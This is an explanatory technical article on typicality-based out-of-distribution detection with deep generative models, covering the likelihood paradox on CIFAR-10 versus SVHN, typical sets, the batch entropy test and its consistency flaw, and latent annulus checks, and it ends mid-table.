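# Typicality tests for out-of-distribution detection and the dispute over why they help

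## Why high likelihood does not mean familiar data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier trained to label photographs of animals and vehicles will still give one of those labels to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. An OOD detector checks each input first and flags ones like this, so that the system can abstain or pass them to a person.

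Typicality tests are a family of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors that use a generative model, one that has learned to produce new data resembling its training data. They flag an input if its likelihood under the model, or its internal code, is either too high or too low. Researchers turned to them after the older, simpler practice of flagging only low likelihood failed on pairs of datasets that no person would confuse. The tests often do better, but researchers still disagree about why.

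Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat out-of-distribution detection as a statistical test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that the input x came from the distribution of the training data, P, called the in-distribution. The alternative is that x came from some other distribution, Q, called the out-distribution, which the detector's designer does not know in advance. The detector flags x if its score φ(x) falls below a threshold k.

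Choosing k means trading off the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. Plotting the first share against the second for every possible k gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under that curve, the AUROC, is the usual measure of a detector. The AUROC is the probability that φ(x) > φ(y) for an x drawn at random from P and a y drawn at random from Q, which is the probability that the detector rates the OOD input as more suspicious. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Values well below 0.5 mean that the detector usually rates the ordinary input as more suspicious.

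### Bishop's rule and the models behind it

The oldest candidate for φ is the density of the training data. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed a practical obstacle to using neural networks in industry. It was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of errors. His test case was a network for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Later authors take from him the rule of estimating the density p(x) of the training inputs and distrusting the network wherever that density is low, because it was trained on few examples from those regions and has little basis for a prediction there.

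Applying the rule to images requires a density over thousands of pixel values at once. Histograms and other classical estimators often fail in very high dimensions, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) note in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists. Deep generative models are now used instead. Many are trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model's parameters to make the average of log p(x) over the training data as high as possible. Model families differ in how they obtain p(x) and whether they can compute it exactly.

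A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a noise vector z of the same size, its latent code. Training shapes f so that the codes of training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian. If g is the Gaussian density, the log-likelihood is exact and has two terms:

log p(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how probable the latent code is. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Determinants of large matrices take a lot of computation, so flows use layers that make them easy to compute. A coupling layer, for instance, leaves half of the coordinates unchanged and rescales and shifts the other half by amounts computed from the first half. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. Much of the research on typicality tests uses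 Glow, a 2018 flow for images that has such layers.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, take the pixels in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it. The product of these conditional probabilities is the exact likelihood of the image. The decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) turns a random code, usually much smaller than the image, into an image plus some noise. The likelihood of a given image is then an integral over all the codes that could have produced it. Nobody can compute that integral for a realistic decoder, so a VAE gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

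Diffusion and flow-matching models are the newer kind. A flow-matching model learns a velocity field that carries Gaussian noise step by step to data. Its training objective involves velocities and not likelihood, but one can still compute an image's likelihood after training by following the field backwards from the image to its noise vector and adding up the field's divergence (how fast it spreads or compresses nearby points) along the way. The image's log-likelihood is the log-density of the noise vector minus the accumulated divergence. Diffusion models add randomness as they generate, but they have a deterministic counterpart that allows the same calculation. Generative adversarial networks have no tractable likelihood, so Bishop's rule does not apply to them.

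The rule is still in use. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of brain activity, includes it among its methods, with densities from a flow-matching model. *FlowGuard* (2026), a system for detecting attempts to steal the intrusion detectors of energy networks, flags queries whose likelihood falls below the range of legitimate ones. Its designers warn, however, that the direction of the signal has to be calibrated for each dataset and model, since OOD data sometimes have the higher likelihood.

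### The 2018 finding

That warning goes back to a DeepMind paper, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), in which Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether generative models could do what Bishop's rule requires. They trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing, and another on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then gave each model a second dataset with images of the same size. The clothing model received handwritten digits from MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 model received house numbers from SVHN, a dataset drawn from Google Street View.

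They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images of the same kind | Images of the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. A difference of about one bit per pixel value adds up over the 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3) in a CIFAR-10 image, so the log-likelihood of an SVHN image was on average about 2,290 nats above that of a CIFAR-10 test image. (A nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits.) The SVHN histogram as a whole was shifted to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so the gap did not come from a few odd images. A Glow trained on SVHN itself reached 2.057 bits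 per dimension on SVHN test images, and the model trained only on animals and vehicles came within a third of a bit of that.

The result held when Nalisnick and colleagues varied the set-up. Models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, also gave SVHN higher likelihood than their own data. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect as Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

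The flow's log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, the log-probability of the latent code and a volume term. The latent codes of SVHN images were slightly less probable than those of CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the volume term was much larger for SVHN and outweighed this difference. The volume term therefore seemed to be the cause, so the researchers built a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every input. SVHN images still received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

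They could partly explain the result for this constant-volume version by approximating the log-likelihood with a second-order expansion around the mean image. The two datasets have roughly the same mean image, so the difference in their log-likelihoods depends on the curvature of the log-density multiplied by the difference in their variances. The curvature is negative whatever the model's parameters, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. Summed over pixels, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. They describe SVHN as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Consistent with this account, moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised its likelihood. They concede that the expansion is crude, and the result for arbitrary parameters applies only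 to the constant-volume flow.

The problem persists after eight years of better models. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, cite AUROC values below 0.1 for flows on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, applied Bishop's rule to flow-matching models they had trained. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the AUROC was 0.105, meaning the rule misordered about nine in ten pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. When the models were trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.980.

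Flagging high likelihood instead would raise the first figure to 0.895 but lower the second to 0.020, and a designer who does not know Q has no way to choose between the two rules. For some pairs of datasets, neither rule helps. When the same researchers tested their CIFAR-10 model against CelebA faces, likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.496, which is about chance.

### Where the samples of a distribution fall

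Besides failing as detectors, these models oddly give high likelihood to images they don't generate. The CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers high likelihood, yet it never produces them when it generates images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) pointed this out and gave a starker example from the FashionMNIST model. Of all the inputs tested on that model, the all-black image had the highest density, yet nobody had seen the model generate one.

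A region of high density can still produce few samples, because a density is not a probability. The probability of a region is the integral of the density over it, so it depends as much on the region's volume as on the density. In high dimensions, the volumes of different regions can differ by enormous factors.

Information theory has a precise way to describe where samples do fall. The entropy H of a distribution p is the expected value of −log p(x) when x comes from p. It is the average surprise of a sample, in nats or bits. Now take N independent draws x₁, …, x_N. For a small positive number ε, the typical set consists of all sequences of N draws that satisfy

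H − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) ≤ H + ε

A sequence belongs to the typical set if its average surprise is close to the entropy H. By the asymptotic equipartition property, which is the law of large numbers applied to −log p, the average surprise of N independent draws converges to H as N grows. For large enough N, therefore, the typical set has probability greater than 1 − ε, so nearly every sequence drawn lies in it.

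The most probable sequence may well lie outside the typical set. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. A particular sequence with 900 heads and 100 tails has a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴¹. But there are roughly 10¹⁴⁰ such sequences and only one with all heads, so in practice one sees about 900 heads and never 1,000. The all-heads sequence is too probable to be typical, because its average surprise is 0.15 bits per toss, well below the entropy of 0.47 bits.

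A Gaussian shows the same thing for continuous data. Let x have d = 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The log-density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, the mode of the distribution. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normals, which has mean 3,072 and standard deviation √6,144 ≈ 78.4. The distance itself is therefore close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4, and it varies by only about 0.7 from one sample to the next. The samples form a thin shell, and the middle is empty. The chance that a sample falls within even half that radius is smaller than 10⁻⁴²⁴.

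The log-density of an average sample is ½ × 3,072 = 1,536 nats below that of the mode. Across samples, the log-density has a standard deviation of half of 78.4, or 39.2 nats. The mode is thus about 39 standard deviations above the average sample, far outside anything the distribution would produce, yet Bishop's rule would rank it as the most familiar point.

As the distance r from the origin increases, the density falls in proportion to exp(−r²/2), but the amount of space at that distance grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹. Their product peaks at a radius of about 55.4. Nalisnick and colleagues also describe the shell in terms of the typical set. For a single draw from this Gaussian, the condition above reduces to ½|d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε. The left side is zero for any point at radius √d and 1,536 nats at the mode. They illustrate this with a Gaussian over images whose mean is a uniform mid-grey. The plain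 grey image has the highest density, but none of the samples looks like it.

With a small change, the example reproduces the 2018 finding even though the density is exactly right. If the out-of-distribution samples come from a second Gaussian with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1 in each coordinate, they fall at a radius of about 49.9, closer to the mean than the shell is. Their log-density under the first Gaussian is on average 292 nats higher than that of its own samples, a difference of more than seven standard deviations. Bishop's rule would have an AUROC of almost zero against them. A two-sided rule, which flags a log-density far from the average in either direction, would catch nearly all of them. Nalisnick and colleagues built their typicality test on this idea and set its threshold by resampling held-out data.

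It is less clear how far this picture applies to photographs. Gaussian samples concentrate in a thin shell because their coordinates are independent, so the 3,072 coordinates of one sample act like N separate draws. The pixels of a photograph depend heavily on one another, so one can question whether a single image has a typical set at all. The likelihoods of real images also vary widely. When Bomatter and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the CIFAR-10 images, which were the familiar data, had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods.

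Two explanations of the 2018 finding now compete. The first is that images of house numbers lie in a region where the density is high but the total probability is tiny, like the region around the mode of the Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed this for the fitted model, and later authors extended it to the true distribution of the data. If they are right, even a perfect density model would make the same mistakes under Bishop's rule, and a detector should check whether an input belongs to the typical set.

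Zhang and colleagues reject that view, which they call the typical set hypothesis. They attribute the problem to misestimation, meaning that the fitted density differs from the true one. We would not expect to draw an image of a house number from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, even with unlimited samples, so the true density of such images should be zero and the model's high density is an error. On this account, typicality tests may help because they compensate for the model's errors.

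## A test that compares likelihood with entropy

In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition of the typical set into a test for any generative model whose likelihood one can compute or closely approximate. The test assumes that all M inputs in a batch came from the same distribution and classifies the batch as a whole. M can be 1, but the test works better on larger batches, and many deployed systems already process inputs in batches because it is more efficient.

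The test can be right to flag a batch even if every image in it is in-distribution. For example, it should flag a batch of MNIST images that are all the digit 1, because an ordinary batch contains a mixture of digits.

### The procedure

Let p be the density of a model trained on N images. The test statistic for a batch x₁, …, x_M is

ε̂ = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − Ĥ |

The first term is the average surprise of the batch, and Ĥ is an estimate of the model's entropy. Because of the absolute value, a batch can fail by being too probable as well as too improbable.

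The entropy of a deep generative model has no formula, so one has to estimate it. One way is to average −log p over many images generated from the model. The other is to average it over the N training images, which is called the resubstitution estimator. Nalisnick and colleagues use the training images because detection was markedly better with them, and they attribute the difference to the model's imperfect fit to the data.

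With generated images as the reference, the test checks whether a batch is typical of the model, while with training images it checks whether the batch has about the same average likelihood as the training data, regardless of whether the model would generate images like those in either set. The two checks are equivalent only if the model fits the data perfectly.

The threshold comes from the bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a statistic varies by recomputing it on resampled data. The whole procedure is as follows:

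1. Average −log p over the training images to get Ĥ.
2. Take a validation set of images that the model did not see in training, and draw K batches of M images from it, with replacement.
3. Compute ε̂ for each of these K batches.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the K values.
5. When a new batch of M inputs arrives, compute its ε̂ and flag the batch if the value exceeds the threshold.

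Everything up to step 4 happens before deployment, although each batch size needs its own threshold. The resampling uses validation images because models overfit. The 2018 Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave its training images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 test images, so a threshold based on training images would be too tight and flag too many ordinary batches.

In the experiments, K was 50, and larger values made little difference. The 99th percentile of 50 numbers lies between the two largest, so one or two unusual resamples effectively set the threshold.

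### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that the training images have an average −log p of 100 nats, and that ten validation images have the values 88, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 104, 106, 110 and 113. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let M be 4 and K only 5. The five resampled batches might be

- 92, 99, 104, 113, with mean 102 and distance 2 from Ĥ;
- 88, 95, 97, 106, with mean 96.5 and distance 3.5;
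- 99, 101, 101, 110, with mean 102.75 and distance 2.75;
- 104, 106, 110, 113, with mean 108.25 and distance 8.25;
- 92, 95, 101, 106, with mean 98.5 and distance 1.5.

With so few resamples, we can use the largest distance as the 99th percentile, so the threshold is 8.25. For single images, the threshold is likewise the largest distance among the validation images, which is 13. The results for three new batches are as follows.

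| Invented values of −log p | Mean | Distance from 100 | Verdict on the batch | Verdicts on single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 98, 103, 108 | 101 | 1 | passes | all pass |
| 89, 90, 91, 94 | 91 | 9 | flagged | all pass |
| 80, 85, 116, 119 | 100 | 0 | passes | all flagged |

The second batch resembles the house numbers given to the CIFAR-10 model, since every image in it is more probable than average. Bishop's rule would accept it. Four such images together are unusual, even though none of them is unusual alone. In the third batch, every image lies outside the range of the validation set, but the batch passes because the high and low values cancel, which a test based on an average cannot detect.

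### Alternatives from classical statistics

Statisticians already had goodness-of-fit tests of whether observations come from a stated distribution. Many use the cumulative distribution function, which for a single variable gives the probability of a value at or below x. One sorts the observations, finds the fraction at or below each x, and compares it with the probability under the stated distribution.

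This does not work for images. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the cumulative probability at x is the probability that every coordinate of a draw is no greater than the corresponding coordinate of x. A generative model supplies a density, but nobody can integrate it over such a region. The observed fractions don't help either. If the coordinates were independent, the chance that a draw fell below the median in all of them would be 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, so the observed fraction would be zero at almost any point.

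One way around the problem is to reduce each image to its log-likelihood and run a classical test on those values. Nalisnick and colleagues tried two such tests. Student's t-test compares the average log-likelihood of the batch with that of the training set, relative to the variation within them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of log-likelihoods, so it can detect a difference in spread or shape even if the averages agree.

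Another approach compares images with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two inputs. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarity within the batch to the average similarity within the training set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result is near zero if both sets come from the same distribution. Kernelized Stein discrepancy needs no reference images because it compares the batch with the model, using the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x. For data that follow p, certain averages involving this gradient are zero for every suitable test function. The discrepancy measures the batch's largest departure from zero across these functions.

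Both kernel tests worked well only with a kernel that multiplies the gradients of the log-likelihood at the two images, so they too depended on the generative model. The researchers also found both tests too slow for online use on the colour datasets and ran them only on greyscale images. MMD's running time grows with the product of N, M and the number of pixel values, whereas the typicality test only adds up M numbers once it has the likelihoods. Another baseline, based on the distance of latent codes from the Gaussian shell, did poorly in most cases.

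### Results by batch size

For each dataset, the experiments used 5,000 images from the test split as the validation set and divided another 5,000 into batches. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. The table gives the share of out-of-distribution batches that the typicality test flagged. NotMNIST contains images of letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
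|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
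| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of batches of ordinary test images for the colour datasets, and between 1% and 5% for FashionMNIST. The 2018 finding became famous for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. For that pair, the false alarm rate was about 1%, and the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten, while Bishop's rule would have passed nearly all of them.

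The t-test did almost as well as the typicality test. With the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged 44% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten. With the ImageNet model, it flagged 72% of CIFAR-10 batches of 25, compared with 74% for the typicality test. The bootstrap helped mainly with greyscale batches of two. Under PixelCNN, for example, the typicality test caught 56% of MNIST batches and the t-test 23%, though the typicality test also had a higher false alarm rate (3% against 1%). Since the t-test doesn't use entropy or typical sets, most of the success in these experiments comes from comparing average likelihoods and flagging differences in either direction.

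The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged nothing in batches of two, but it was the best method on the hardest colour pair, where it flagged 89% of CIFAR-10 batches of 25 under the ImageNet model. The kernel tests were erratic. Under the Glow model trained on clothing, kernelized Stein discrepancy flagged 76% of MNIST batches of 25 but no NotMNIST batches.

### Failures and the consistency claim

PixelCNN's 1% on NotMNIST is no better than chance, and larger batches did not help. The log-likelihoods of the letters and the clothing had almost the same distribution under this model, so no test on likelihoods alone could separate them. MMD, which also uses the images, flagged 36% of the batches of two and all batches of ten. The typicality test detected the same letters easily with the VAE, but needed batches of 25 with Glow. All three models approximate the density of the same clothing images, so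 the differences must come partly from the models.

Two more failures involve colour images. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA faces and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the likelihoods of all three datasets peaked at nearly the same value. The CIFAR images were on average even closer to Ĥ than the held-out faces, so any threshold low enough to flag them would have flagged the faces too. When the same team trained Glow on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at M = 150.

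A statistical test is consistent against an alternative if its chance of detecting that alternative approaches 1 as the sample grows. Suppose that the batch comes from a distribution with density q. As M grows, its average surprise converges to the cross-entropy −E_q[log p(x)], the expected surprise under p of a draw from q. The statistic, using the model's exact entropy H[p], therefore converges to

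| −E_q[log p(x)] − H[p] |

The limit is zero if q = p. Nalisnick and colleagues state that for any other q it is positive unless the typical set of q lies inside that of p. To prove this by contradiction, they suppose that the limit is zero, so that the cross-entropy is within ε of H[p], and conclude that the typical set of q must lie inside that of p.

That last step is wrong because the cross-entropy is an average over draws from q. If it equals H[p], most long sequences drawn from q belong to the typical set of p, but some sequences in the typical set of q may not.

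A one-dimensional counterexample takes p to be the standard normal distribution and q the uniform distribution between −√3 and √3. Under p, the surprise of x is ½ log 2π + ½x². The average of x² is 1 under both distributions, so the cross-entropy and H[p] are both about 1.419 nats, and the statistic converges to zero. Yet the typical set of q does not lie inside that of p. Because q is uniform, every sequence of values in its range has the same surprise under q and is typical, including the all-zero sequence. Under p, that sequence has an average surprise of 0.919 nats, half a nat below the entropy, so it is not typical for any ε below ½.

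The correct condition is simpler. With the exact entropy and a threshold that shrinks to zero as M grows, the test is consistent against q if and only if the cross-entropy differs from H[p]. Since the cross-entropy equals H[q] plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), a standard measure of how far q departs from p, the test is blind whenever

H[q] + KL(q‖p) = H[p]

The test misses a distribution that differs from p if its entropy is lower than p's by exactly its divergence from p. In the counterexample, the entropy of q is 1.242 nats and the divergence is 0.176. Given enough samples, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the likelihoods would detect the difference, because the variance of the surprise is 0.2 under q and 0.5 under p.

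In practice the blind spot is wider than a single value. The test uses the training average in place of H[p], and as M grows the bootstrap threshold approaches the gap between the training and validation averages instead of zero. For the 2018 CIFAR-10 figures, with test images as the validation set, that gap is 0.078 bits per dimension. Any dataset averaging between about 3.31 and 3.46 bits per dimension would pass, however large the batch.

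The CIFAR-100 result fits this account better than Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. The test flags only a fifth of batches of 150 images, so the two datasets must have nearly equal average likelihoods under this Glow. The datasets also have different classes, so neither is a subset of the other. Even if CIFAR-10 were a subset, that would not explain the failure, because Nalisnick and colleagues' condition for failure requires the typical set of the new data to lie inside that of the model, not the reverse.

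### Errors that a larger batch does not remove

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived a bound that separates two reasons why an ordinary batch may fail a typicality test. Let P be the true distribution of the training data and p the fitted density, and centre the typical set on the true entropy of P. The probability that a batch from P falls outside this set satisfies

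Pr(outside) × ε² ≤ KL(P‖p)² + (1/M) Var[log p(x)]

where the variance is over draws from P. The second term reflects the natural variation in likelihood between ordinary images, and it shrinks as the batch grows. The first reflects the misfit of the model, and no batch size reduces it.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show how the misfit affects a test. They used probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution from sums and products of simple ones and give exact likelihoods. Unlike the 2019 procedure, theirs drew its reference samples from the trained model, because they wanted a test that needs no real data after training. They aimed for a 5% false alarm rate and averaged the results over five tabular datasets, including census records and measurements from electric motors.

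| Batch size | Out-of-distribution batches flagged | Real held-out batches flagged | Batches sampled from the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| 500 | 77% | 42% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 75% | 5% |

Larger batches made the typicality test better at detecting unfamiliar data, but also more sensitive to differences between the model and the real data it had learned from. At a batch size of 1,000, the test wrongly flagged three-quarters of in-distribution batches. It still flagged only about 5% of batches sampled from the model itself, so the extra false alarms came from errors in the model's learned density rather than from the statistical test.

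MMD had the same problem, with 81% false alarms at that size. Bhumika K and colleagues propose a test that compares likelihoods at many points inside the circuit. It kept false alarms to 18% on the tabular data, but the rate rose to 82% on full-resolution MNIST, which the circuits fitted poorly.

The 2019 procedure avoids most of these false alarms by using real images to estimate Ĥ and set the threshold. If the model gives ordinary photographs lower likelihoods than its own samples, the reference shifts accordingly. Nalisnick and colleagues note that with a perfect model, one could draw samples from the model instead of a validation set.

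### One input at a time

In many applications, a single verdict on a whole batch isn't very useful, because the inputs may come from different sources. A hospital, for example, needs to know which of 25 patients' recordings is unusual. Morningstar and colleagues object to the batch test for this reason. It assumes that the inputs are all familiar or all unfamiliar, and its performance drops noticeably as the batch size falls to 1.

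With M = 1 the sum has a single term, and the test flags x if

log p(x) < −Ĥ − ε  or  log p(x) > −Ĥ + ε

This is a two-sided likelihood test centred on the training average, and Bomatter and colleagues describe typicality tests as essentially that. The law of large numbers no longer helps, and averaging no longer reduces the variance in the bound above.

The Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, whose log-density has a standard deviation of 39.2 nats, illustrates the loss. Samples from a second Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.99 per coordinate have an average log-density under the first that is 30.6 nats higher. That shift is less than one standard deviation for a single input, so a two-sided test on single inputs would catch few of these samples. The average of 25 inputs has a standard deviation of 7.8 nats, so the same shift is almost four standard deviations.

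The single-input version also cannot detect a change in the mixture of familiar inputs, such as a run of only 1s. But high and low values cannot cancel each other out as they did in the third invented batch.

Bomatter and colleagues compared the single-input test with Bishop's rule on their flow-matching models, with these AUROC values:

| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | Bishop's rule | Single-input typicality |
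|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 |

The test detects unfamiliar images much better than a one-sided test when their likelihoods are higher than those of familiar images, and slightly worse when they are lower. Some loss in the second case is unavoidable, because a two-sided test with the same rate of false alarms has to split them between both ends of the distribution and therefore flags fewer images at the end where the unfamiliar ones lie.

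Still, 0.790 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is well short of the 0.895 that flagging only high likelihoods would give. CIFAR-10 images vary so much in likelihood that many of them lie further from the average than the SVHN images do. Most of the 150 images that the test rated most suspicious were CIFAR-10 photographs of simple scenes, with likelihoods even higher than those of the SVHN images. On CelebA the test did worse than chance, because the likelihoods of the faces cluster more tightly than those of the CIFAR-10 images and overlap heavily with them. Estimating the entropy Ĥ from validation images instead of training images made little difference, changing the SVHN figure from 0.790 to 0.803 and the CelebA figure from 0.421 to 0.420.

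Another experiment tested the same CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption. The average AUROC rose from 0.59 with Bishop's rule to 0.69 with the typicality test. Much of the gain came from blur and reduced contrast, which make images smoother and raise their likelihood. The AUROC rose from 0.19 to 0.69 for reduced contrast and from 0.20 to 0.68 for Gaussian blur. For frost, which lowers the likelihood, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.71.

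The same pattern is stronger in brain recordings. For *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments of hospital EEG and created out-of-distribution data by altering the test recordings in ways that can happen in practice. When they smoothed the signal by removing all activity above 15 Hz, Bishop's rule almost always ranked altered segments as less anomalous than unaltered ones, with an AUROC of 0.016, while the single-input typicality test reached 0.975. When they measured every channel against a different reference electrode, which lowered the likelihood, Bishop's rule scored 0.950 and the typicality test 0.937.

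The typicality test did worse when the channels were shuffled, with an AUROC of 0.726 against 0.823. It was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.507, for mild changes that barely affected the likelihood, such as removing activity above 45 Hz from recordings that already stopped at 50 Hz.

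## Tests on the latent code

For a normalizing flow, the log-likelihood of an image is the log-density of its latent code plus the volume term. If z = f(x) is the code, d is the number of pixel values and the codes should follow a standard Gaussian, the identity is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖z‖² + log |det ∂f/∂x|

A likelihood test uses only the sum of the latent log-density and the volume term. Another family of tests drops the volume term and examines the code z itself, because we know in advance what distribution z should have. We can't write down the typical set of CIFAR-10 photographs, but if the flow fits perfectly, their codes are draws from a standard Gaussian, so they lie in a thin shell of radius √d. These tests therefore depend on how well the fitted map turns ordinary images into Gaussian noise.

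### The annulus check

The simplest of these tests measures how far a code lies from the shell. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) used it as a baseline for an ensemble method. The score is the distance from the code to the nearest point on a sphere of radius √3,072 ≈ 55.4, which is | ‖z‖ − √3,072 |, so the test flags codes that are too close to the origin as well as those too far from it.

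With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the check had an AUROC of 0.744 against SVHN, compared with 0.075 for likelihood. It did worse than likelihood on CelebA faces (0.229 versus 0.756) and small ImageNet images (0.123 versus 0.938). The check's AUROCs on these two datasets are far below 0.5, which means that the codes of their images usually lay closer to the theoretical shell than those of CIFAR-10 images did.

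Choi and colleagues found out why by plotting the radii of the latent codes. Their Glow model mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54. The radius of a true Gaussian sample has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so these means are between 2 and 19 standard deviations too small, even for the familiar images.

A small error in likelihood can cause this. Suppose that the codes of the training images have a mean squared length of 48² = 2,304, where 48 is midway between 42 and 54, instead of 3,072. Multiplying every code by a constant c adds d log c to the volume term and changes −½‖z‖² to −½c²‖z‖². The best choice is c² = 3,072/2,304, which puts the codes at the right radius and raises the average log-likelihood by about 58 nats per image, or 0.027 bits per dimension. A flow's likelihood can therefore be within 0.03 bits per dimension of a better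 fit while its codes are ten standard deviations from the shell.

Choi and colleagues also inferred from the high likelihood of SVHN images that the images' codes must lie nearer the origin. This does not follow, because the volume term alone can raise the likelihood. It did so in the Glow model from the 2018 DeepMind paper, where the codes of SVHN images were slightly less probable than those of CIFAR-10 images, and so slightly further from the origin.

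### Why it can disagree with the entropy test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the annulus check into a batch test and compared it with their own entropy test, which compares likelihood with entropy. They set the threshold by resampling validation images, as they did for the entropy test, and false alarms stayed at or below 4%. The table gives the share of out-of-distribution batches that each test flagged.

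| Glow trained on | Batches from | Annulus, M = 2 | Annulus, M = 10 | Annulus, M = 25 | Entropy test, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 96% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9% | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% |
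| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 15% | 57% | 20% |

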